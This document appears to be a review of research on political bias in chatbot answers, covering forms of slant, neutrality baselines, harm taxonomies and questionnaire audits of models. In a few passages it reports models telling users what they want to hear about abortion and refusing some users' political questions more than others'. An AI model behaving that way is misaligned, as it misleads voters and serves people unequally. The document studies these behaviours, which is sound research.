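# Political bias in language-model answers and its risk to people who rely on them for political information

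## What political bias in an answer is and how it can go unnoticed

A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to write replies to what users type. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are chatbots that run on such models, and hundreds of millions of people get answers to political questions from them, according to *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026). A model is politically biased if its answers systematically favour one political side, party or position over others, relative to a stated baseline.

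Suppose a voter asks a chatbot what the minimum-wage measure on her state's ballot would do, and the state budget office has estimated that it would raise pay for 200,000 workers and eliminate 15,000 jobs. One answer might be: "The measure would raise pay for 200,000 workers. Business groups warn that it could eliminate jobs, perhaps 15,000." Another might be: "The measure would eliminate 15,000 jobs. Supporters claim that it could raise pay, perhaps for 200,000 workers." Both answers give the correct figures, but each presents one estimate as fact and the other as a claim by an interested group. The voter would come away thinking of the measure mainly as a pay rise if she read the first answer and mainly as job losses if she read the second.

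An answer's slant is its political lean, which can lie in what it includes, leaves out, stresses or hedges. The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro (2005) described the same thing in news reporting. Their paper, *Media Bias and Reputation*, compares how three outlets opened stories about a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra, all based on the same underlying facts. Fox News led with American forces killing at least 54 Iraqis while fending off ambushes. The New York Times led with the commanders' account and added that Iraqis disputed the death toll. Al Jazeera stressed that the commanders had no proof and that the only bodies at the hospital were those of civilians.

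An answer is slanted if it favours one side, and a model is biased if its answers favour one side overall. A model that gave the first minimum-wage answer half the time and the second the other half would mislead many voters without favouring a side overall. Models do vary in this way from one run to the next, and Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that a model could be neutral on average and still biased in a specific instance. A single answer, whether slanted or balanced, is therefore weak evidence of whether a model is biased.

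Bias is also different from error. If a chatbot gives the wrong closing time for polling stations, the mistake favours nobody unless it affects one side's voters more than others. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), an account by ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, of its own tests, notes that bias may appear "even when individual facts are correct".

Sources disagree about whether expressing an opinion counts as bias. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim et al., 2026) argues that it need not, since a person who hates cats is not biased against them if he dislikes all animals equally. But OpenAI includes expressing personal political views among its five measures of bias. Under the definition used here, bias requires a pattern, so a single opinion does not qualify but a long run of opinions on the same side does.

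Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift its answers towards the views the user appears to hold. Timoneda ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six deployed systems, varying only the political identity the user revealed. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT mirrored the views of users on both the left and the right, so each user got a slanted answer but neither side was favoured overall. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, adapted its answers only to conservatives, which made it both sycophantic and politically biased.

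Bias, finally, can occur without anyone intending it, whereas deliberate persuasion requires somebody with an aim, such as a campaign that sets up a chatbot to win votes. Phan and colleagues call the unequal treatment they measure "manipulation", but their tests detect a pattern in the text and cannot show a purpose behind it. A user who asks for a speech against the wage measure and gets one has no reason to complain of bias, provided that a user on the other side would get an equally good speech in favour.

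### The forms slant takes

No answer can include everything, but the selection is slanted when the standard for inclusion depends on the side, as when an answer includes a study that supports a wage measure and leaves out an equally good study against it. Omissions are harder for the user to deal with, because a voter cannot weigh a cost she has never heard of and does not know to ask about it. An answer can also treat the sides in unequal depth. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which describes the company's tests of its own model, gives the example of a model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one position and only bullet points for the other. A reader of both would conclude that the second position has less to support it, when the model has only presented it in less detail.

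Order and wording can bias how readers take the information an answer includes. If a sentence says that a speech was well received and that it contained controversial claims, the clause that comes last tends to determine the reader's impression, as Phan and colleagues illustrate with two versions of such a sentence. In other cases the opening matters most, because a hurried reader may read no further. Word choice can present a judgment as a description. "Inheritance tax" and "death tax" name the same tax, and an economist who "noted" something sounds more reliable than one who "claimed" it.

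Unequal hedging also distorts the user's sense of how certain things are. Both figures in the minimum-wage example come from the same office, but each answer hedges only one of them, with "could" and "perhaps". The voter will discount that figure and trust the other, with no reason to do either. *Clash of Languages* (2026) measures this imbalance with a model judge, a language model that scores other models' answers against written criteria. The judge rates how heavily a model hedges when arguing for a position and when arguing against it, and the imbalance is the difference between the two ratings.

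The same subtraction works for refusals. The harm to users is clearest when refusals are unequal, because supporters of one side get help that supporters of the other are refused. Timoneda found that Claude answered strongly conservative users on abortion 35 percent of the time and almost never answered anyone else. Fisher and colleagues add that a refusal can keep members of a minority from learning their rights.

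A one-sided choice of sources misleads even a careful user when she tries to check an answer. If every expert and link comes from one political camp, the links lead her to more of the same view, and checking makes her more confident in a lopsided account. Phan and colleagues divide this and related ways of slanting an answer into 38 techniques.

### Why a single answer hides it

Covert bias is unequal treatment of opposing sides that is hard to see in any single answer but becomes visible when someone compares answers. Each choice that contributes to it has an innocent explanation. For example, including a caveat about job losses in an answer that supports one side is good practice. It becomes evidence of bias only when compared with an answer supporting the other side that lacks a caveat about wages, and that answer may be in another user's conversation.

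A reader of the Fox story on Samarra could also read the Times, and probably knew something about the politics of each. A voter who asks a chatbot gets one reply, written for her, in private. The reply has no byline and often no declared viewpoint that she could correct for. Developers tend to advertise neutrality instead. OpenAI, for example, says that ChatGPT should have no political bias in any direction.

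In Gentzkow and Shapiro's mathematical model of the news market, outlets slant their reports less when readers can check them against events or a competitor's account. The model predicts little slant in weather forecasts and more in discussions of tax policy or foreign wars, where the truth comes out late or never. It describes firms trying to attract readers, so it applies to chatbots only by analogy. Still, feedback is just as slow for a chatbot's answer about a ballot measure, and the answer arrives without a rival account to check it against.

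The voter could ask a second chatbot, but this helps only if the second one leans differently. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Americans rate the default answers of five models. Four of them (GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Llama Maverick) got higher average approval from the liberal side of an issue than from the conservative side. Only Grok 4.1 got nearly equal approval from both sides.

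### Where a slant can enter

There are four main places, in the order in which a developer builds and runs a chatbot.

1. Training text. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in huge collections of documents, and so picks up which arguments are common and in what words people make them. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the data behind three open models (OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia). Only a few percent of documents had a clear political lean, but among those the left-leaning ones outnumbered the right-leaning ones in every collection, by a factor of between 1.7 and 6.3.

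2. Tuning on human preferences. People rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model called a reward model learns to predict the rankings, and the developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. In the usual formula, the chance that raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2 is exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)), where r is the score, so a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance. If raters find one side's phrasing more reasonable, the scores absorb that taste. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models and found that they matched the opinions of some American groups consistently better than others. The best match was with Southerners with less formal education, which should discourage easy guesses about whose taste prevails.

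3. The system prompt. This is the set of standing instructions that a provider gives the model before the user types anything. When Phan and colleagues added Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness to Claude Opus 4.7, its score for symmetrical rhetoric rose from 39 to 51 percent and its score for direct help fell from 64 to 52. Businesses that build their own products on Claude can write different instructions, Anthropic notes, and need not follow its standards of even-handedness.

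4. Retrieved web pages. Many chatbots search the web and summarise what they find, so the search ranking becomes part of the answer. Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, found before the 2024 American election that the mix of issues in answers from Microsoft's web-connected Copilot closely resembled that in results from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. According to *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), left-leaning outlets made up 26 percent of the news citations of Google's models and right-leaning outlets under 1 percent. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) reports a leftward average for every engine it covers, so the lean in sources may not be peculiar to AI.

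Developers disclose only part of this process, and Timoneda observes that an outsider usually cannot tell which step produced a given behaviour.

### Neutral compared with what

Every claim of bias depends on a neutrality baseline, the standard against which the researcher measures an answer. In an invented example, five parties are standing in an election and a chatbot's overview of the campaign mentions parties 20 times. Six of those mentions, or 30 percent, are of one party.

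| Baseline | Share the party should get | Share it got | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mention of all five parties | 20% | 30% | +10 points |
| Votes at the last election | 12% | 30% | +18 points |
| Current polls | 18% | 30% | +12 points |
| News coverage | 30% | 30% | 0 |

A researcher who judges the answer against news coverage will find it fair, while one who judges it against past votes will find it badly skewed, and neither has made a mistake. Each standard has its own problem. Giving every party equal mention favors tiny parties, using past votes favors incumbents, and using news coverage repeats any distortion already in the press.

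In the week before the European Parliament election of June 2024, Damião and colleagues asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, neutral questions in the languages of five countries. Radical-right parties got more mentions than their polls or past results would justify, but not more than their share of media coverage, which was already high. The sample was small (128 answers, including Copilot's), and a mention may be hostile. Counting mentions can also suggest the opposite bias from rating sources, since a left-leaning newspaper may write about the radical right every day.

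Other baselines do not use shares. Anthropic asks for equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis for opposing viewpoints. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), a comparison of two online encyclopedias, uses a standard of due weight, under which an article presents significant viewpoints "fairly and proportionally" and does not exaggerate fringe ones. Studies that give models political questionnaires often treat the middle of the scale as neutral, or compare the model's position with where experts place parties. Stray and colleagues object that nobody has shown that the zero point of such a test is neutral.

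### Whether neutrality is possible

Fisher and colleagues go further and argue that no baseline can be fully neutral. Moderate views are a political position too, so a model cannot become neutral by choosing the middle. Taking no position is not neutral either, because it favours whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everyone ranks first. They also give a technical reason, which is that people with views of their own write the training text and rank the answers.

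They still propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". Each has a drawback. Refusing to answer is safe but unhelpful. Presenting all reasonable views is informative, but someone must decide which views are reasonable. Another approach, which they call reflective neutrality, has the model mirror each user's bias, which most other researchers would call sycophancy and consider a fault.

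The argument works against anyone who promises a perfectly neutral chatbot, but it is a much weaker objection to measuring unequal treatment. Researchers can send a model matched requests, two prompts with the same wording and opposite political subjects, and compare the answers. If the model writes an essay when asked to argue for one party's health plan but lectures on the issue's complexity when asked to argue for the other's, it has treated the two requests unequally, wherever the true political centre lies.

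Critics can still dispute whether the two subjects are really counterparts. Phan and colleagues, for instance, pair systemic racism with rugged individualism, and a critic could fairly say that these are not opposites. Equal treatment is also the wrong goal when one side has better evidence, and the same researchers list false balance as a form of bias. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes one way to handle this, a flowchart based on interviews with senior experts. The flowchart sorts a prompt by type, then applies the standards for that type, and ends in a yes-or-no verdict on "approximate neutrality".

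Stray and colleagues reply more directly, by defining neutrality in a way that people can test. They start with the answers that could not please one side more without pleasing the other less, and define the neutral answer as the one among these that the two sides approve of most equally. In their study, 7,434 Americans rated answers on 20 disputed issues from 0 to 1. GPT 5.4's default answers averaged 0.72 from the liberal side and 0.60 from the conservative side. When the researchers had the same model write one short paragraph for each side, the averages were 0.69 and 0.68.

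Equal approval does not show that an answer is accurate, however, since an answer could win it by leaving out what both sides would rather not hear. The study covers questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon, but not questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. Even on questions of value, some participants objected to hearing the other side at all. On abortion, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent when the answer gave both sides instead of only their own.

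## Theory: representational harm and the harm to the person who asks

Unequal treatment of two requests matters because it may harm someone. Since 2017, researchers in language technology have studied who is harmed and what the harm consists of. They developed their terms with race, gender, religion and disability in mind, and those terms fit some slanted political answers well and others badly.

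### From two kinds of harm to five

In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford and colleagues divided the harms of automated systems into two kinds. Allocative harm occurs when a system withholds a resource or opportunity from a group, as when a loan-screening program rejects reliable borrowers from one ethnic group more often than those from another. Representational harm occurs when a system depicts a group in a stereotyped or demeaning way, or leaves it out. An image search for "doctor" that returned only men might lead users to think of doctors as men, even though it would not directly deny any woman a job.

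*Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) used this distinction to sort 146 papers on bias in systems that process written text. The papers rarely explained which behaviour was harmful, in what way and to whom. About a third gave no ethical reason for concern and focused mainly on accuracy. Thirty papers cited allocative harm as a motive, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it. Some measured stereotypes inside a model and justified this by citing hypothetical effects on job applicants if an employer used the model to filter CVs, but did not test for those effects.

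Researchers also used the same word for quite different faults. They wrote of "racial bias" when a system associated African-American names with unpleasant words, and also when a filter rated tweets in African-American English as more offensive than other tweets. Unpleasant associations harm the people a text is about, whereas a faulty filter harms the people who write the text. "Political bias" is similarly ambiguous, since a slanted answer can harm the people it describes or the person who reads it. Blodgett and colleagues left out papers on media bias, the field closest to political slant, so their counts don't cover research on chatbots and politics. Their question of who is harmed still applies to that research, because a study that reports only that a model scores left of centre leaves it unanswered.

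*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), a report from the AI company DeepMind, sorts 21 risks into six areas. Discrimination includes stereotypes and models that work worse for some social groups. False or misleading information is a separate area, and its harms include leaving users less well informed. The slanted minimum-wage answers in the previous section belong there because they mislead the voter without depicting any group. The team wrote the report before ChatGPT existed and labelled some of the risks as anticipated rather than observed.

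*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) is a broader review of 172 papers and frameworks that identifies five types of harm. It keeps the allocative and representational types and adds harm between people (such as harassment), harm to society as a whole, and quality-of-service harm. Quality-of-service harm occurs when a system works worse for some users because of who they are, as when speech recognition fails more often for speakers with certain accents. Those users lose part of the benefit or must do extra work to get it. The two original types are prominent in this scheme partly because "allocative harm" and "representational harm" were among the review's search terms.

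### Harm to a group's standing and harm in the mind

Most of these writers see representational harm as something that happens to a group. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, studied programs that label photographs, and they hold that the harm is to a group's standing in society and so affects all its members, including those who never meet the system. They distinguish four forms:

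- Reifying a group means treating its boundaries as natural and fixed, as a program does when it sorts every face into one of two genders.
- Stereotyping includes labelling female doctors as nurses.
- Demeaning includes attaching the label "costume" to a religious group's wedding clothes.
- Erasing includes failing to label a menorah when labels exist for Christian objects.

They also found that researchers measure such faults in five ways: looking for labels that should never appear, comparing how often labels go to different groups, comparing accuracy between groups, changing one feature of an image to see whether the labels change, and inspecting the program's internal workings. Researchers can use any of the five to study any of the four harms. Matched requests also change one feature and compare the results, so they too can be used to study any of the harms. A gap between two matched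 answers shows unequal treatment, but the researcher must still argue separately for what harm it does.

Fixing one harm can make another worse. If a developer removes all labels for social groups, the program can no longer apply them wrongly, but it also stops recognising those groups. Similarly, a chatbot that refused to describe any party's voters would avoid stereotyping them but could not help a user who wanted to understand them.

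In *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms*, Chien and Danks (2024) argue that representational harm consists of damaging changes in what people believe, feel or consider possible. They object that most definitions look only at outward behaviour, such as derogatory language or discrimination. They describe a loan applicant whom a system rates as a credit risk but who gets the loan anyway. She loses no money but may think worse of herself.

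Chien and Danks's main example is a real conversation with a version of ChatGPT whose knowledge ended in January 2022. The user asked for famous soccer stars, and it named only men. Chien and Danks see arguably no direct allocative harm, because the user got "informative, if biased, answers". But a girl who plays soccer might conclude that players like her are unlikely to win recognition, and stop considering the sport as a career. They list this as a reduction in the options a person considers, and suggest measuring such changes with existing psychological questionnaires.

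This account includes harm to the person reading an answer, which the focus on group standing tends to leave out. It remains a proposal, however, because the harms listed beside the conversation are questions about what a reader might feel, and nobody tested any readers. Measuring the effects would mean questioning people before and after they used a chatbot, perhaps for years, and then separating the chatbot's influence from everything else in their lives. Chien and Danks also accept that an unflattering association sometimes describes the world fairly and can be useful to policymakers.

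### What an utterance does and what follows from it

In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues at Microsoft Research (2025) argue that researchers in this field confuse what a system does with the consequences, because they use "harm" for both. To separate the two, they draw on the philosopher J. L. Austin's theory of speech acts, which analyses how people do things by speaking, as when a diner makes a request by saying "Can you pass the salt?"

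1. The locution is the words themselves, in their order.
2. The illocution is what the speaker does in saying them, which here is to make a request. One result follows at once by the conventions of language, namely that the diner has asked the neighbour for something.
3. The perlocution is what happens in the world as a result. The neighbour may pass the salt, pass the pepper or throw the salt across the room.

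A chatbot has no intentions, so the team bases the second step on how a human reader would naturally take the words.

Stereotyping, demeaning and erasing belong to the second step because they are things an output does. The harm, which belongs to the third step, is the entrenchment of a harmful social hierarchy, an arrangement that gives some groups more power, status, privileges, resources or opportunities than others.

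The three acts are defined by which comparisons an output makes. A stereotyping output presents a group's members as alike and as different from other people, and treats the trait in question as a mark of genuine membership. One of the team's examples is "Women are terrible at math." A demeaning output also sets a group apart and presents it as lower, but does not treat the trait as a mark of genuine membership. An erasing output makes the hierarchy look simpler than it is, for instance by denying that bisexual people exist. The team divides these acts into 36 finer patterns, including one for caricaturing an individual as a member of a group.

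The scheme's value shows in its treatment of lost public participation. Su Lin Blodgett's 2021 doctoral thesis included this in a list of representational harms, alongside stereotyping, and defined it as people becoming less able to join in public debate and democratic decisions. Corvi and colleagues answer that a loss of participation is an effect, so nobody can establish it by reading a system's outputs. A researcher would have to follow people over time under different experimental conditions. The same holds for claims about chatbots and elections. Researchers can establish that answers favour a party by reading them, but they need evidence about readers to establish that the answers changed what anyone believed or did.

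The framework does not keep to this line entirely. Corvi and colleagues say that entrenchment happens when a system produces an output, before any reader has changed her mind. If so, entrenchment follows from the text by definition, and no experiment with readers could provide evidence against it. The framework also judges individual outputs and does not compare how often or how well a system treats different groups, though Corvi and colleagues believe they could adapt it to do so. As it stands, it would therefore miss most covert political bias.

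### The view from people who have to measure it

Between June and August 2024, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues interviewed 12 people whose jobs included testing language-model systems for representational harms. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) reports that all 12 had met obstacles to using the public datasets, tools and scores that academics had built for this testing. No more than two of them used any one instrument.

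Interviewees often questioned the tests' validity. One examined a dataset meant to reveal gender bias in hate-speech detectors and found that many of its samples merely contained words about gender. Others said that general-purpose tests did not fit their products, such as a workplace assistant. Half distrusted public benchmarks because a model may have seen the test questions in training. One described getting a number and having to ask, "when will this number become problematic?"

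Some of these complaints would apply to any test of a model, but *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier report on the same interviews, counts how many interviewees described problems specific to representational harm. Nine of the 12 said that measuring it took more, or different, information than measuring other harms. Six mentioned context, such as knowing which groups a system might hurt and how. Two saw less commercial reason to measure it than to measure, for example, quality-of-service harm. The interviews cannot show how common these problems are. The researchers wrote to 73 strangers and got one interview, and people who had struggled were probably more willing to talk.

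A measure from the period shows why the question about numbers is a fair one. Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms*, tested 24 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2 that newer systems have long since replaced. They used sentences about 13 marginalised groups, some harmful and some harmless, and calculated each sentence's perplexity, which is high when a model finds the wording unexpected. They divided this by a toxicity rating that people had given the sentence, from 1 for harmless to 5 for very harmful. The safety score was then

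S = U / (n × m)

where n and m are the numbers of harmful and harmless sentences, and U counts the pairs in which the harmful sentence has the higher adjusted perplexity (a tie counts as half). A perfect model would score 1.

Every model scored poorly, below 0.5, for every group, but much of this seems to come from dividing each sentence's perplexity by its harm rating. A harmful sentence with a perplexity of 40 and a rating of 4 counts as 10. This puts it below a harmless sentence with a perplexity of 30 and a rating of 1, even though the model found the harmful sentence less likely. Harmful sentences were on average less likely than harmless ones in all seven families of models that Hosseini and colleagues tested. Measures of political lean involve similar choices, and a reader needs to know them to interpret a score.

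### Three political cases

An invented party, the Rural Alliance, helps to test how far these ideas carry over to politics.

In the first case, a user asks who votes for the party, and a chatbot answers that its voters are country people who distrust experts. This answer has the form of a stereotype because it presents the voters as all alike and different from everyone else. If the chatbot went on to call a pro-science member "not a typical Alliance voter", it would also make distrust of experts a mark of the true supporter. The answer harms the party's supporters, most of whom will never see it. A statement that 60 percent of the party's voters live in villages, if true, would be a description and not a stereotype.

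Corvi and colleagues treat "Sally is terrible at math" as a remark about one person, even if it matches a stereotype of women. By the same reasoning, an answer that calls the Alliance's leader dishonest may be unfair to her, but it does not stereotype her voters.

A chatbot that caricatured every party's voters equally would do representational harm without favouring a side, so stereotyping supporters is not necessarily political bias. To find bias, a researcher could ask a model to describe typical voters of each party, compare the descriptions with survey data on actual voters, and check whether the distortion was worse for one side. Test sets built for other purposes are of limited use here. None of Hosseini and colleagues' 13 groups is political. They mention another collection of prompts, BOLD, that covers political ideology, but its prompts come from Wikipedia and were not designed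 to draw out stereotypes.

In the second case, a user asks which parties are standing, and the chatbot never mentions the Alliance. This looks like erasure, because the answer makes the field look simpler than it is. It also resembles the soccer conversation, in which a list left some people out without saying anything bad about them. The case is plausible, since some parties were almost absent from chatbots' answers when researchers asked for Dutch voting advice.

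But this is harder to call a harm than the menorah case. A chatbot that names five of twenty parties has to leave out fifteen, and whether an omission is unfair depends on the neutrality baseline. A short overview can reasonably omit the Alliance if it has 0.2 percent of the vote, but the omission needs explaining if it has 12 percent and the chatbot names smaller parties instead. The loss also falls on different people. The party may lose votes, which resembles an allocative harm, although the chatbot does not itself allocate seats. Its supporters may feel that they do not count, and the voter who asked never gets to consider a party she might have chosen.

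In the third case, two students ask for help with a debate. One wants arguments for a rival party's housing plan and gets five developed paragraphs. The other wants arguments for the Alliance's plan and gets two vague ones. Neither answer describes any group of people, so nobody has been stereotyped or demeaned. If the comparison with social groups holds, the literature offers several ways to classify the harm.

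| Work | Nearest category for the thinner answer |
|---|---|
| Blodgett and colleagues | Representational harm, which for them includes unequal performance across groups |
| Weidinger and colleagues | Discrimination, through lower performance for some groups, or misinformation if the answer misleads |
| Shelby and colleagues | Quality-of-service harm, or allocative harm if it withholds information people need to take part in society |
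| Chien and Danks | Representational harm, if it changes what the student believes or considers |
| Corvi and colleagues | Quality-of-service harm |

Quality-of-service harm is the best match, though not an exact one. That category covers systems that work worse because of who the user is, whereas here the answer is thinner because of what the user asked about. The student may be an opponent of the Alliance whose teacher assigned her its side. How much worse off the party's supporters are as a group depends on how much more often they ask about its plan than other people do. If 80 percent of supporters' questions about housing concern their own party's plan, and 20 percent of other people's questions do, supporters get the thin answer four times as often. If everyone asked about both plans equally often, the gap between the groups would disappear, but anyone who asked about the Alliance's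 plan would still get worse help.

The category fits without adjustment when a chatbot varies its service with the user, as some do. Timoneda found, for example, that Claude was more likely to answer questions about abortion from strongly conservative users.

### What the asker loses

The cases leave out a harm that can occur even when all users are treated alike. If every voter who asks about the minimum-wage measure gets the first of the two slanted answers quoted earlier, the service is equally good or bad for everyone, and no group is depicted. But every voter who relies on the answer still comes away with a distorted idea of how certain the two estimates are. Philosophers call this kind of harm epistemic because it affects a person as someone who knows things or is trying to find them out.

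Epistemic harm affects people on both sides of an issue. A supporter of the wage measure may like an answer that plays down the job losses and rate the service highly, but the answer leaves her less prepared to decide or to respond when somebody raises the objection. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to this harm, though it may help identify thin or unhelpful answers, since those may annoy the people who get them.

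Chien and Danks describe how chatbots could make such harm more likely. They point to the lack of a byline and to people's tendency to remember what they see first and to find a statement more believable when they have heard it before. They argue that the most common view in the training text could therefore come to look like the only one. They suggest showing several candidate answers so that users can see that others were possible. Many chatbots now cite web pages, which removes part of the problem, but the choice of sources can still be one-sided.

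The pair could have separated this harm from representational harm. They put both under one name because both involve changes in people's minds. For political answers, keeping them apart is more useful because they require different evidence. A researcher would test for harm to the Alliance's supporters by looking for changes in how other people see and treat them, and for harm to the asker by checking whether she knows less, holds a less accurate view or has considered fewer options than she would have after a balanced answer. A voter who already knew both estimates might lose nothing, even if the answer was plainly slanted.

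The asker's loss may also be allocative in some cases. Shelby and colleagues include information among the things a system can withhold, including information people need to take part in society on equal terms, which would seem to cover voting information. But they limit allocative harm to historically marginalised groups and to areas that affect material well-being, such as housing, work and health care. A refusal to tell members of a poor minority how to register to vote could therefore qualify, but a slanted summary of a tax plan, given to everyone, does not.

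### Whether a party is like a social group

How much of this literature applies to politics depends on whether a party's supporters count as the kind of social group it is about. Corvi and colleagues come closest to addressing this. They separate broadly experienced hierarchies, such as race, gender, age and religion, from narrower ones based on interest groups, sports teams or universities. They argue that harm in the narrower kind may be less severe because people usually join by choice, the rankings are less stable, and members have no history of systematic exclusion. Neither list includes political affiliation, though both are open-ended.

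Choice is a weak reason to leave politics off the list of broadly experienced hierarchies, since the list includes religion, which people can also change. Many people inherit a party from their parents, much as they inherit a faith, and would find it hard to give up. The argument from history depends on the country. In a one-party state, known opponents of the government may lose their jobs or their freedom, and a chatbot that described them as traitors would reinforce a hierarchy as real as any in this literature. Party support also overlaps with region, class, religion and ethnicity, so an answer that demeans a party's voters can indirectly demean the poor or the devout.

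The case against protecting political affiliation in the same way as race is that parties have to compete for power and face criticism of their ideas. Corvi and colleagues explain that race or gender should have no bearing on who holds power, but that political support should matter a great deal, because an election gives power to the side with more support. Losing an election is not in itself an injustice to a party. Parties also stand for ideas, and citizens need to be able to hear that an idea is mistaken or cruel. If developers gave affiliation this protection, a chatbot might withhold fair criticism of a party's programme to avoid demeaning its voters.

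Representational harm is also difficult to apply to political bias because most of these writers define it as adding to the disadvantage of groups that already have less power. Political bias, as defined here, can work against either side, so an unfair answer about the governing party is as biased as one about the opposition. To apply the idea of hierarchy to two large parties that take turns in office, a researcher would first have to decide which one is subordinate. Their supporters would disagree, so the study would have taken a side before it began.

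These objections are much weaker against protecting voters from caricature than against treating parties as protected groups. A chatbot can report that critics consider the Alliance's farm policy ruinous without calling Alliance voters ignorant. The idea of representational harm is useful for statements that demean voters, and most useful where those voters are a vulnerable minority. Unequal hedging, a missing counterargument or a thin answer about a policy usually doesn't depict anyone, and is most likely to harm the person who asked.

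## Questionnaires put to models, and where the lean comes from

The most common way to test a model for political bias is to give it a questionnaire written for people and see where its answers fall between left and right. Many reports that chatbots lean left come from these tests.

### How a model answers and gets a score

The Political Compass Test, an online quiz from 2001, is the usual choice. It has 62 propositions, and the respondent must answer each with "strongly disagree", "disagree", "agree" or "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The quiz places the respondent on two scales from -10 to +10, one from left to right on economics and the other from libertarian to authoritarian on social questions.

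One of the propositions is "The rich are too highly taxed." A researcher asks the model for its opinion of this sentence, lists the four possible answers, and usually tells it to pick one. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) scores "strongly agree" as 2, "agree" as 1, "disagree" as -1 and "strongly disagree" as -2, and reverses the sign if agreement is the left-wing answer. Agreement is the right-wing answer here, so a model that strongly disagrees scores -2, the furthest left possible. The model's overall position is its average score across all the propositions.

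If the model is open, a researcher can read the probability of each option instead of taking a single reply. Suppose the model gives "strongly disagree" 50 percent, "disagree" 30, "agree" 15 and "strongly agree" 5. The item scores (0.5 × -2) + (0.3 × -1) + (0.15 × 1) + (0.05 × 2) = -1.05, which is much milder than the -2 a single reply would probably have given.

The quiz's weights are secret. Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, reconstructed them by submitting 372 random sets of answers to the website. Only 18 propositions affect the economic score, and each counts heavily. Under the reconstructed weights, a model that answered at random would often score about two points left or right of centre, so a single economic score of -2 is weak evidence that a model leans left.

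Other studies use opinion polls to measure how far a model's answers are from those of real voters. In an invented example, 60 percent of Democrats say taxes on the rich are too low, 30 percent say they are about right and 10 percent say they are too high. Among Republicans the shares are reversed. A model always answers "too low". The usual measure, the Wasserstein distance, is based on how many answers would have to change, and by how many steps, to turn one set into the other. To match the Democrats, 30 percent of the model's answers would have to move one step and 10 percent two steps. That is an average of 0.5 steps per answer, or 0.25 when divided by the maximum of 2. The distance to the Republicans is 0.75, so by this measure the model is closer to Democrats on this question.

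### The results of 2023 and 2024, and the objection to them

Early results mostly showed a lean to the left. As Törnberg and Schimmel recount, Hartmann and colleagues placed ChatGPT in the left-libertarian quarter of the political compass in 2023. In the same year, Santurkar and colleagues found that leading models matched educated, liberal Americans better than they matched the general public. According to *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), Rozado reported in 2024 that the lean was in the same direction across questionnaires. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) treats the number of such papers as convincing evidence that the lean exists.

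The number of papers means less if they share a method and a flaw. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 studies that had given the Political Compass quiz to a model. All 12 tested some version of GPT-3.5, and 10 used prompts meant to force the model to choose an answer.

In January 2024 the team gave the quiz to ten models without forcing them to pick an option. Three of the four GPT models never picked one, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral, failed to do so about a quarter of the time. The researchers read 100 of the replies that did not fit the format. The model argued for both sides in 63 of them, argued for one side in 22, and refused to answer in only 6. Forcing a choice therefore produced answers that users would not have seen.

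Small changes in wording also affected the scores. GPT-3.5 scored -1.5 on the economic scale and -1.9 on the social scale when asked how it "perceives" the propositions, but -3.2 and -4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. That gap is larger than the one between the website's own placements of Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten wordings, the model gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, but it always stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant. The objection therefore weakens claims about how far left the model was more than claims about the direction of its lean.

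A tendency to agree with whatever the prompt says does not explain the direction of the lean either. Törnberg and Schimmel count 36 propositions on which agreement is the right-wing answer and only 20 on which it is the left-wing one, so that tendency would move a model's answers to the right.

### Newer models and better tests

To address the wording problem, Debevc and colleagues tested eight open models, from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families, in 300 combinations of language, phrasing, answer labels and other details, and averaged the results. The larger models still came out left-libertarian on average. Switching between the 14 languages often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points, with no simple divide between widely used languages and less common ones.

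The study also shows that a careless test can make a model appear to hold a political position it doesn't have. With the options in their normal order, a model that always picked the first one would score +4.36 on the social scale, which looks firmly authoritarian. The smallest Gemma model scored close to the centre because it was unable to do the task, rather than because it was moderate. Only half of its answers pointed left, exactly what chance would produce.

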